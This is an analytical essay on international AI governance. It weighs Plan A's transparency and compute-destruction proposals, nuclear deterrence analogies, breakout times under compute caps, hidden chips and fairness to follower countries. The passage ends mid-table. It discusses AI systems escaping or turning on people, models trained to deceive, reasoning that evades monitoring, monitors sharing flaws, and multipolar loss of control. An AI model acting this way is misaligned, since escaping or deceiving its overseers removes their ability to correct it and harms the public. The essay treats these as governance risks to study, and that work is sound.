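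Companies would have to publish nearly all their research code and logs, though not their model weights, and anyone could rent computing time to experiment on the newest models. Rival companies could then audit one another, since they have the expertise and gain from exposing a competitor. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with parts of the plan but loves its push for transparency and diffusion, even though his employer would have to give away its methods.

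A METR staff member's account in Planned Obsolescence shows how hard it is now for outsiders to study AI companies. When METR assessed the risk of these companies losing control of their models, it had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked. The account is good evidence against secrecy, but it doesn't show that more companies are needed. Outsiders could study a single company just as closely if the law made it publish everything.

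Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. A commons could bring in many outside scientists without creating dozens of new commercial rivals, so it might provide much of the benefit described in the fourth premise with less risk.

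Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, makes a different objection, that governments have abused concentrated power far worse than companies have. AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the American president can already commandeer a company or block its models with export controls, and that open research would let the public see more of what the government does. One of the plan's authors conceded in the comments that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a real drawback if they use that power badly. Kokotajlo doesn't think openness would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, and claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the alternatives.

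### How well rivals can watch one another

More developers means more potential violators as well as more people watching them. Suppose each developer is equally likely to break the rules in a given year, and each rival that examines its work has a 30% chance of noticing. With $n$ developers, the expected number of unnoticed violations, compared with one developer that nobody watches, is

$$n \times 0.7^{\,n-1}$$

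This assumes that every developer can examine every rival. If each instead has the staff for one full examination a year and must divide it among its rivals, each developer's chance of noticing falls to $0.3/(n-1)$.

| Developers | Each examines every rival | Each divides one examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 22 |

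In the middle column, the number of unnoticed violations rises at first and drops below its starting level only when there are seven developers. In the last column it keeps rising. The second premise therefore depends heavily on how much effort it takes to examine a rival. Public logs that anyone can search would greatly reduce that effort, which is a strong argument for open research. But the middle column also assumes that rivals don't all miss the same violations, and noticing a violation helps only if somebody can then stop it.

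### What a path to parity offers each side

Kokotajlo calls open research a serious concession to China because the United States would give up its lead in methods. The United States would keep its lead in chips, and the deal in the scenario locks in some of that advantage. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also thinks an enforced tie would suit China, because China is losing the race.

A critic of the AI Futures Project scenario doubts that China sees things this way. The critic thinks China is perhaps eight months behind in AI models but ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

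That is probably right, but it also gives the leader less reason to agree. A path to parity makes agreement more likely only if the leader gets something it values more than its lead. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States would avoid a possible war, an AI it can't control, and a struggle between the president and a company's chief executive over who commands the most powerful AI. An American official who doesn't expect AI to become that powerful would see little point in the trade.

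A ceiling that makes everyone's models about equally good also wouldn't be enough to keep rivals in balance. AI Futures Project argues that whoever has the best AI systems will soon control most of them, since they are easy to copy. Once models are about equal, however, the number of copies matters more. With nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine copies for each of China's. Differences in growth would matter too. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The scenario therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

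### The nuclear debate

Political scientists have debated for decades whether more nuclear states make war less likely. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that they may, because nuclear weapons make war so destructive that governments become cautious. Britain and France stumbled into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory, he wrote, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were very careful during the Cuban missile crisis. To deter a rival with a larger arsenal, a country needs only enough surviving weapons to make an attack not worth the punishment.

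Scott Sagan answered Waltz in a later book with the same title, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), which the two wrote as a debate. Stable deterrence requires that nobody attacks a rival while it is still building its arsenal, that each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and that nobody uses a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz expects governments to meet these requirements because it is plainly in their interest. Sagan replies that armed forces run the weapons, not ideal governments, and that large organizations follow routines and pursue narrow goals of their own. Military officers, for example, learn to seek decisive victory and leave the aftermath to politicians, so they are more likely than civilians to favor attacking a rival before it is ready. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan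 only once.

Sagan's argument applies fairly well to AI companies. A company may want to avoid a disaster while its sales team pushes for an early release and its engineers cut a test short to meet a deadline. Sagan drew his main evidence from the United States, because problems that appear in a professional military under civilian control are probably worse elsewhere. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is similar evidence, because OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers.

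Waltz's argument is also less favorable to thirty developers than it first appears. He thought two great powers were more peaceful than several, because each knows who threatens it and can judge the other's strength. With thirty developers, there are 435 pairs of rivals instead of one. Waltz wasn't worried that the spread of nuclear weapons would end the two-power world, partly because several small arsenals combined don't equal a large one. Developers can pool their chips, however, so several followers together could upset a balance between the leaders.

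He also welcomed how slowly nuclear weapons had spread. Only seven states acquired them in the first 35 years, counting India and Israel. Under a fixed compute cap, though, a follower could match the leader's current model in six months.

The closer parallel may be with states that stop short of a bomb. Political scientists call the ability to build one quickly nuclear latency, and call it hedging when a government deliberately keeps that option open. Developers at a ceiling are similar because they could train a forbidden model but haven't. Japan has had the plutonium and the expertise for decades, and it accepts international inspections. Iran enriched uranium to near weapons grade while restricting inspectors, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Stopping short seems stable when others can check that a state has stopped and don't much fear its intentions.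 But two cases are weak evidence, especially since Japan is an American ally.

Sagan recommended something close to latency even for the superpowers. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store the parts of their weapons separately and put civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. For AI developers, the equivalent would be to keep the chips needed for a forbidden training run scattered or under someone else's control, so that a developer at the ceiling could not easily exceed it.

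### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI may endanger whoever holds it. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, but Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. This gives even a selfish government a reason to limit its own AI, which strengthens the case for restraint. It also weakens the case for balance, because deterrence only works on someone who fears retaliation, and threatening OpenAI would have no effect on a model that had escaped from it.

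AI is also much more useful than nuclear weapons in domestic politics. Kokotajlo notes that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, whereas superintelligence would help in any political struggle. Foreign rivals might not intervene against an AI-assisted takeover, particularly if the new dictator left them alone.

The nuclear balance Waltz describes is stable partly because one side's better missiles don't make the other side's missiles useless. AI systems may have to compete directly, such as when one searches a network for flaws and another tries to fix them first. A modest lead could then matter a great deal, though nobody knows whether a half-year lead in methods would defeat a follower's defenses.

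Warning signs are also less clear for AI than for missile launches. Radar can detect a launch, and each government knows that the other can see it. The critic of Plan A asks how well deterrence would have worked if governments had relied on a panel of quarrelsome experts to decide whether a launch had happened. An ambiguous AI test result could put regulators in that situation. Rivals could overlook a real danger or respond to a false one, and threats against one another's data centers would make a mistake more harmful.

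### Whether balance keeps AI under control

Thirty evenly matched developers could all lose control of their systems. The argument for balance relies on the ceiling to prevent this, because rivals can only help with monitoring. Plan A uses rival companies' AI systems as monitors, which helps if the systems have different flaws. But open research would encourage everyone to copy the best methods, so the monitors might have the same flaws as the systems they monitor. Requiring a few developers to use different methods would help, though it would probably make their models worse.

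Competition can also erode human control even if no single AI system rebels. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his main story, companies replace their managers with AI because automated companies make decisions faster and outcompete the rest. These companies then trade mostly with one another, and people no longer understand what the economy is producing or why. By the time everyone sees that production no longer serves human needs, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. Each AI system may have done what its company wanted. Replacing any one company wouldn't help, since a competitor would take over its role.

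A low ceiling would prevent this if the permitted models weren't good enough to run companies. Plan A's ceiling is higher than that, and few Americans in the scenario keep their jobs, so the conditions for Critch's story would largely be in place. The citizens' dividend would let people keep some economic power. Open research would show whether a company had trained its AI to deceive people, but Critch's story could happen without deception. Requiring people to approve certain decisions would be a stronger safeguard, though every company would have a commercial reason to make the approval a formality.

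### Attack, collusion, racing and openness

A balance among developers does little about small groups that don't care whether they survive. Kokotajlo considers misuse by such groups mostly manageable except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defense. He would strengthen defenses, train models to refuse dangerous requests and keep weights secret so that nobody can undo that training. AI Futures Project would also limit the data leaving research data centers to about a megabyte a second. At that rate, someone could still steal a terabyte of weights in less than 12 days, so most of the protection would have to come from monitoring the outgoing data.

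Rivals could also collude. Kokotajlo worries that "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" might do so. In the comments on the critique, one reader argued that for every plan that spreads power, the participants would prefer a similar plan that keeps power for themselves. Adding participants makes a secret conspiracy harder. If each has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 41% with five participants and 96% with thirty. But governments that controlled all the data centers could stop publishing and might not need secrecy.

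Open research could weaken the pressure on close rivals to cut corners. AI Futures Project gives the example of models that reason in written English, which people can monitor. A company whose model could reason without words might gain an advantage, so each company has a reason to look for a way to do this before its rivals do. If rivals could copy the method at once, companies would have much less reason to look for it. Government audits alone would not have this effect, because a company could still keep its discovery from competitors.

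Krier says forced disclosure would destroy the incentive to find new methods. AI Futures Project agrees but considers this an advantage. Krier adds that using a ceiling to spread AI is a little like calling rent control a housing policy. He has a point about access, because a ceiling helps developers catch up without giving anyone more use of AI. Forced disclosure could also discourage some safety research, since companies might avoid tests whose results would embarrass them.

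The cost that matters most for balance is that secret projects can read published research too. AI Futures Project's very rough estimate is that 67% of progress in methods would leak under full publication, 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centers, and 14% if researchers were not allowed to leave them. Take the hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips, which needs a 67-fold gain in efficiency to match the world's starting level. If efficiency triples each year and the project does no research of its own, a leak of share $s$ gets it there in

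$$\frac{\ln 67}{s \times \ln 3} \text{ years}$$

That is 5.7 years under full publication, 8.1 with filtering and 27 with researchers confined. If publication and regulation cut efficiency growth to 1.5-fold a year, the full-publication figure rises to 15.5 years. So openness is worth the risk only if it comes with a substantial slowdown in research. AI Futures Project accepts the leak because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

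### When the case succeeds

The number of developers can make the world safer only if each one adds very little risk of catastrophe. Suppose each has the same independent yearly risk and the ceiling lasts ten years:

| Yearly risk per developer | Ten-year risk, 5 developers | Ten-year risk, 30 developers | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 95% | 56 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 26% | 21 |
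| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.5 |

If a permanent seizure of power would be as bad as the other catastrophes, the extra 25 developers have to reduce its chance by more than the added risk in the last column to be worthwhile. If that chance is 10% with five developers, removing it completely would justify the added risk in the bottom row but not in the other two. Most of the protection probably comes from the first few independent rivals in different countries, so the case for five developers over one is much stronger than the case for thirty over five.

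A yearly risk as low as 0.01% would require a ceiling low enough to keep models from becoming catastrophically dangerous, even as methods improve while it is in force. Detection would have to catch any developer that exceeded the ceiling before the others fell too far behind to respond. Hardly any developers could be reckless, because even one with a 5% yearly risk would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, whatever the other 29 did.

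Defense also has to keep up with what the permitted models can do, and a ceiling that holds gives defenders more time than a race would. Once they have fixed most of the software flaws that the permitted models can find, another developer with a similar model adds little danger. Biological defense is slower, since vaccines need trials and buildings need better ventilation. A government could therefore reasonably let many developers reach a ceiling that is safe for software while keeping the permitted models away from dangerous biology until biological defenses are ready.

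## How quickly a developer could break through a cap

A balance among developers at a cap also depends on how much warning the others get when one decides to exceed it. Breakout time is how long that developer would then need to train a forbidden model. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country needs to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened that time from two or three months to about a year, mostly by limiting Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges, which are the counterpart of AI chips.

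### Why chips matter more than the cap

If a developer has $N$ chips and each performs $s$ operations per second in practice, training a model that takes $F$ FLOP requires

$$T = \frac{F}{N \times s}$$

The cap doesn't appear in this formula. It only settles which values of $F$ are illegal. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so 100,000 of them reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in

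$$\frac{10^{24}}{100{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} = 25{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

| Chips | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The seven-hour estimate is optimistic, because training steps must run one after another and a fairly small model can't keep 100,000 chips busy. An attempt might also fail and need restarting. But the developer could write the code and collect the data beforehand, while preparing for a legal run.

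Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips wants a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and starts from a model it legally trained at the cap. Lowering the cap from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP shrinks that head start and delays the forbidden model by 2.6 days. Taking away 90% of the developer's chips instead would delay it by about eight months.

Under a cap that covers only training, the developer could legally own all 100,000 chips and use them to serve customers. It wouldn't have to buy or build anything before breaking out, so there would be no unusual orders to notice. A developer with 1,000 chips would need many more to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in a reasonable time, and buying them would probably reveal its plan.

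Inspections therefore have to be frequent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he worried that a company audited every month would have a month to misbehave between audits. A month is just long enough for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run on 100,000 chips. Larsen and Dean want reports every two weeks, which would arrive when the run was about half finished. Continuous public logs, which Kokotajlo prefers, could reveal the run on the first day if the developer didn't falsify them.

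Breakout time also shrinks while a fixed cap is in force. If each year methods become three times as efficient and the developer's chips double, the equivalent of today's 29-day run takes 19 hours after two years.

### Compute overhang

The chips that accumulate while a cap holds are a compute overhang. If the cap collapses, developers can put all of them into training at once, and the race resumes faster than before. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo expects developers to have ten or a hundred times as much compute after some years of Plan A as they had when they stopped.

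In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how Plan A would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

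The group's own uncertainty is wide. In a follow-up for AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in compute slows the explosion sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. For an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year, that range and Davidson's figure give:

| Speedup from each tenfold increase in compute | 3.5 times | 5 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal collapses in 2033 | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
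| Deal collapses in 2040 | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The bottom row extrapolates from an estimate for a tenfold change to a ten-thousandfold one, so its figures in hours mean little. Even on the longest estimate for 2033, governments would have only a month to react.

How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone would see little added danger in a faster one. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion altogether, the extra chips could create a new danger.

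Davidson leans toward the opposite, stopping chip production while letting methods improve slowly. If a deal like that collapsed, developers would have to build new data centers before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo thinks this is reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent a method. Extra chips would also let developers use safer designs that need ten times the compute, such as models that reason in readable text.

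Davidson's best argument is that governments could start by limiting chips and allow more later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centers once they had them. He says the main drawback of limiting chips is that improving models with more compute is probably safer than improving them with new methods. Better methods would also probably leak to secret projects. A fixed cap on training alone has the worst of both approaches, because chips and methods both keep improving under it.

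### Making the new data centers destroyable

Plan A, by AI Futures Project, acknowledges the overhang and recommends that governments deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working.

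*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, explains the reasoning. If the deal broke down, neither country could defend its new data centers, so each would wreck the chips as it left to keep the other from capturing them. Each would still have a smaller stock in "cold storage", in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. The race would then restart from about where it had stopped, ideally without any bombing. The author concedes that without such preparations the buildup could easily leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all. A co-author puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%.

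Destroying the chips would restore the earlier position only for chips. Everyone would still have the published methods, and any surviving factories could replace the chips. Davidson thinks governments would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

Davidson worries most that governments wouldn't carry out the threat to destroy the data centers. Fear of retaliation would discourage a country from punishing a cheater, whereas under nuclear deterrence it stops a country from attacking in the first place. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States has 35%, but China has only 8% of the cold storage and the United States has 80%. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, China's compute would fall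 from over half of the American total to a tenth of it.

Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat is supposed to be very damaging, so that nobody uses it over a tariff. If other governments aren't frightened enough to accept the damage, he argues, the danger is probably not extreme. But this relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his biggest concern is that regulators will approve something very dangerous. Governments would also have to decide quickly, since Davidson thinks a delay of a few days could be fatal. One of his possible fixes is to let reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone intervened.

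### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a similar threat that doesn't depend on an agreement. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run or attacking the data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this situation, because rivals have reason to fear a project whether or not its developer keeps control of the AI. The Center for AI Safety presents MAIM as one of three parts of a national strategy, alongside keeping dangerous AI from spreading and investing in domestic chip production.

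*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls Plan A's threat a version of MAIM. The main difference is that Plan A would prepare in advance, by putting most of the world's new chips where a rival can easily destroy them. MAIM relies on whatever spies and weapons states already have, and can target a single project.

According to the Longterm Wiki, critics from MIRI, the research organization RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that rival projects are hard to observe, the red lines are unclear, and sabotage could escalate. The unclear red lines are a serious problem because no one can say exactly when a "bid for dominance" happens. A compute cap would provide a clear trigger, such as a training run exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP, but only if rivals can measure the run before it ends.

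Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, also worries about escalation. He notes that many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and that Chinese missiles landing there could start a world war. Moving the targets to Mongolia reduces that danger but makes the threat easier to misuse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. An unstable president might also trigger it for no good reason.

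### Chips that inspectors miss

Neither threat works against a data center that nobody has found. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of chips, partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it is hard to hide a site that uses a power plant's worth of electricity. Chip companies' customer records would lead inspectors to most of the chips not found that way.

Two other figures measure different things. Kokotajlo's 99% is the share of useful AI compute in large data centers, most of which governments could declare. A co-author's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute.

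These percentages are less reassuring about a cap than about a race. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Hidden chips | Share of the world's total | Time to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million (all that inspectors miss) | 1.5% | 23 hours |
| 1 million (median estimate of a diversion) | 0.5% | 2.9 days |
| 500,000 (the scenario's example of cheating) | 0.25% | 5.8 days |

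Plan A argues that a project with 0.25% of the chips would fall far behind developers using the rest. But if everyone else had stopped at a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the same project could train a model with ten times that much compute within a week. The top row is a worst case, because the missing chips would be scattered and couldn't easily train one model together. Running 500,000 H100s in one place would take around 700 megawatts, the output of a sizable power station, which is why the scenario places its secret project under a hydroelectric dam.

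Finding a fixed percentage of chips becomes less useful as the total grows. To be sure that fewer than 100,000 are missing, inspectors have to account for 99.95% of the chips if there are 200 million, and 99.995% if there are two billion.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that inspectors could visit data centers, or chips could report their own location. Visits could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Smuggling makes chips harder to count, and Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, treat the flow of smuggled chips to China as a serious problem. Kokotajlo adds that Beijing can't prove it is complying, even if it wants to, unless it knows where the smuggled chips are.

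Larsen says that the team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. An exchange under the forum version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* shows that their model also assumes breakthroughs needing very little compute are rare. Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could do it in a few months with their far larger data centers, so the present situation is even more dangerous than a deal with some cheating. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to no deal, but it doesn't make the hidden chips any less able to break a cap.

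### Two powers or thirty developers

Suppose all developers together have three million chips. If two developers split them equally, each would have 1.5 million and could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 46 hours. If thirty developers split them equally, each would have 100,000 and would need 29 days. Spreading the same chips among more developers gives more warning, provided the developers don't pool them. If fifteen of the thirty pooled their chips, they would need only about 46 hours.

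With thirty developers, though, somebody is more likely to try. If each has a 1% chance of breaking out in a given year, a developer with one rival faces a 1% chance that the rival does so, while a developer with 29 rivals faces a 25% chance that at least one does. That risk might lead a developer that was content to stay under the cap indefinitely to break out before the others do.

How much a developer gains by breaking the cap first depends on how quickly the others detect it. If all the developers have equal chips and the others start training as soon as they notice, the cheater finishes ahead by however long they took to notice. A day's lead would rarely be worth the risk of punishment, but a month's might be. Fast, public detection therefore makes every developer less tempted to cheat, and it matters more with thirty developers because each has more rivals to fear.

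For deterrence, the number of governments matters more than the number of developers, because a government can stop a company on its own territory by cutting off its electricity. Deterrence gets harder when more countries can break out. Davidson imagines Europe catching up and placing some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's chips itself and would have to trust China to help. If China and Europe broke out together, the United States couldn't stop them.

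Punishing one violator among thirty developers by destroying its chips would remove about 3% of the world's compute. That threat is more believable than a threat to destroy half of it, as long as the violator can't retaliate. But each of the other countries might prefer that another country take the risk, and they would have to agree quickly that a violation had occurred.

### Breakout time under each cap

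| Cap | What happens to breakout time |
|---|---|
| Fixed | It shrinks each year as chips accumulate and methods improve |
| Tiered, with a limit on unmonitored chips | It is long for small clusters, but a government that expels the inspectors can still use its large ones |
| Falling | Developers can cross the limit sooner each year, but a given dangerous model takes them as long as under a fixed cap |
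| Staged | It stays the same if chips and the compute limit grow at the same rate, and shrinks if chips grow faster |
| Frontier-linked | Followers need longer to match a leader that keeps scaling up, unless they have spare chips |
| Share of compute | It is short, because companies keep all their chips |

Under a cap at a tenth of the largest run, a follower that needs 93 days for the largest legal run would need 930 days to match the leader's. A company with 100,000 chips that is allowed to use 15% of them for capabilities work would need 193 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP legally, but only 29 days if it moved all its chips to training, including those serving customers.

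Any of these caps would give more warning if governments also limited how many chips each developer could hold. With a limit of 10,000 chips, a $10^{26}$ FLOP run would take more than nine months, but the limit would also restrict how many customers a developer could serve. Hardware that can run a model but not train one would ease some of that restriction. The Plan A author who defends cold storage suggests building chips with a safe model's weights permanently fixed in them, and letting each country keep huge quantities even if the deal collapsed. Their owners could never use these chips for a breakout, but they also couldn't update them to run a better model.

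## Whether it is fair to bind followers as tightly as incumbents

If a cap arrives after the leaders have trained their largest models, many followers will see it as a rule written by the winners. They have four main complaints: incumbents keep the models and profits they made before the cap, followers did little to create the risk, the cap can leave whole countries dependent on foreign AI, and small companies pay proportionally more to comply. These complaints rest on different principles, so a remedy for one may not address another.

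### An equal number and an unequal burden

Suppose a cap limits every new training run to $10^{24}$ FLOP. The incumbent already has a $10^{26}$ model and the newcomer has none. If methods become three times as efficient each year and reach the newcomer half a year late, the newcomer needs 4.7 years to match the old model. Without the cap, a newcomer that started at $10^{24}$ FLOP and quadrupled its compute every year would match it after $t$ years, where

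$$4^{t} \times 3^{t-0.5} = 100$$

This gives about 2.1 years, so the cap protects the incumbent's old model from this rival for an extra 2.6 years. A richer newcomer loses more, because without the cap it could buy a $10^{26}$ FLOP run today for around \$100 million, at MIRI's price of about \$1 million per $10^{24}$ FLOP. Under the cap, it could not do the run however much it was willing to spend.

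The incumbent can also appeal to equal treatment. If it had planned a run of $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the cap cuts that by a factor of 400, while a newcomer that had planned $10^{25}$ loses only a factor of ten. But the newcomer starts with less, and its complaint seems stronger because customers and armies compare models with one another, not with abandoned plans.

The best reply is that the cap exists to prevent new dangers, and people have already used the old models without a catastrophe. Withdrawing them would also hurt hospitals and programmers who rely on them, which is one reason MIRI's draft lets them stay in use. This justifies keeping the models in service, but not letting incumbents keep all the extra profit that the cap protects. A government could tax that profit without loosening the cap.

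### Who created the risk and who could cause a disaster

The complaint about responsibility is familiar from climate negotiations. Rich countries' past emissions are still in the atmosphere and leave less room for everyone else's, but old training runs don't use up a shared budget. The leaders did start the race and publish many of the methods behind it. But a new model is dangerous because of what it can do, and one that escapes from a newcomer's server could do as much harm as one that escapes from OpenAI's.

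Harm from emissions also adds up gradually, so exempting a small emitter does little harm. But a single model could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so even one exemption could defeat the purpose of a cap. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to make the leaders pay more for inspections and compensation, but a poor reason to let followers train larger models.

### Dependence on foreign models

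Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They think other countries that rely on American or Chinese models risk data theft, worse terms or losing access, while those that avoid these models may fall behind economically and militarily.

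The US government already imposed a cut-off in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to end all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restrictions.

A cap could prolong this dependence. Abecassis and colleagues put the AI compute of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. At 40% utilization, those chips together could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 37 days. Under a cap of $10^{24}$, these countries would have to stop training after nine hours and keep buying access to older American models.

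But dependence would probably get worse without a cap. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run's cost will rise from \$500 million in 2025 to \$6.6 billion in 2028. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which examines what happens if countries fail to coordinate, argues that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Almost any government could afford a training run at a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A low cap makes countries more dependent for the first few years, then less dependent if methods keep improving. If the agreement also froze methods, as MIRI wants, the dependence could last as long as the agreement.

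A country may also object that it never agreed to the limit. Signing would formally be voluntary, but under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, only members could own or operate AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. A government that would have to give up advanced computing has little freedom to refuse. The best reply is that a country training a possibly catastrophic model doesn't ask for anyone's consent either. That justifies enforcing a limit against a country that rejects it, but not letting two countries write the limit by themselves.

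### Costs for small companies

A compliance bill that is minor for a large company can stop a small one. Under the principle of need, a rule should ask less of those who can least afford it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a finding that companies spend up to nearly \$35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, not counting certification. At MIRI's price for compute, that is 0.035% of the cost of a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run, 3.5% of the cost of a $10^{24}$ run, and 3.5 times the cost of a $10^{22}$ run.

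A startup could also wait longer for permission to train than the training itself would take. Under the draft treaty, an international agency would have 30 days to respond to a declared run and could extend that period any number of times, subject to appeal. At 40% utilization, a run just above $10^{22}$ FLOP takes about 18 days on 16 H100s.

This is the easiest complaint to answer because it concerns the paperwork, not the limit. Without giving small companies a higher cap, governments could pay for the inspections, cloud companies could count the compute, and the agency could approve routine runs automatically.

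### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known agreement that openly gave its members unequal rights. It recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a weapon before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

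India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argued that the treaty locked in a division between nuclear haves and have-nots based on a cutoff date, and that it restricted the spread of weapons to new countries while letting the five existing nuclear powers build more. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, the year India held its second round of nuclear tests. A compute cap that exempts every model trained before a certain day would invite the same objection.

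The record on disarmament is poor, though there has been some progress. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. It has about 12,000 today. Most of the reductions came from the end of the Cold War and American–Russian deals. None of the five has given up its weapons, and China is building more. The members' review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

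The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology has been kept better. About 30 countries generate nuclear power, and many more use nuclear methods in medicine and farming with help from the International Atomic Energy Agency. But exporting countries still tightly restrict the technology for enriching uranium. In 2008 they also agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which gave India much of the reward for joining the treaty without requiring it to sign.

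Even so, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the notes to the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It credit it with probably keeping the number of nuclear states down. An unfair agreement can evidently last for decades if its members fear the alternative more. The followers made a mistake by accepting a promise without dates. When they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they also gave up their best threat, which was to let it expire. Followers negotiating a compute cap would do better to demand measurable steps from the incumbents, and to make their own obligations lapse if the incumbents miss them.

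Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in October 2026 that AI is hard to compare with nuclear technology because it has so many applications and will affect so many people. This range of uses makes the nuclear bargain harder to copy, because inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb, but the same general-purpose model can help both a doctor and a hacker.

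### Later deadlines for developing countries

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 takes a different approach. It extends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are strong greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Every country has to cut them, but poorer countries start later:

| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
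|---|---|---|---|
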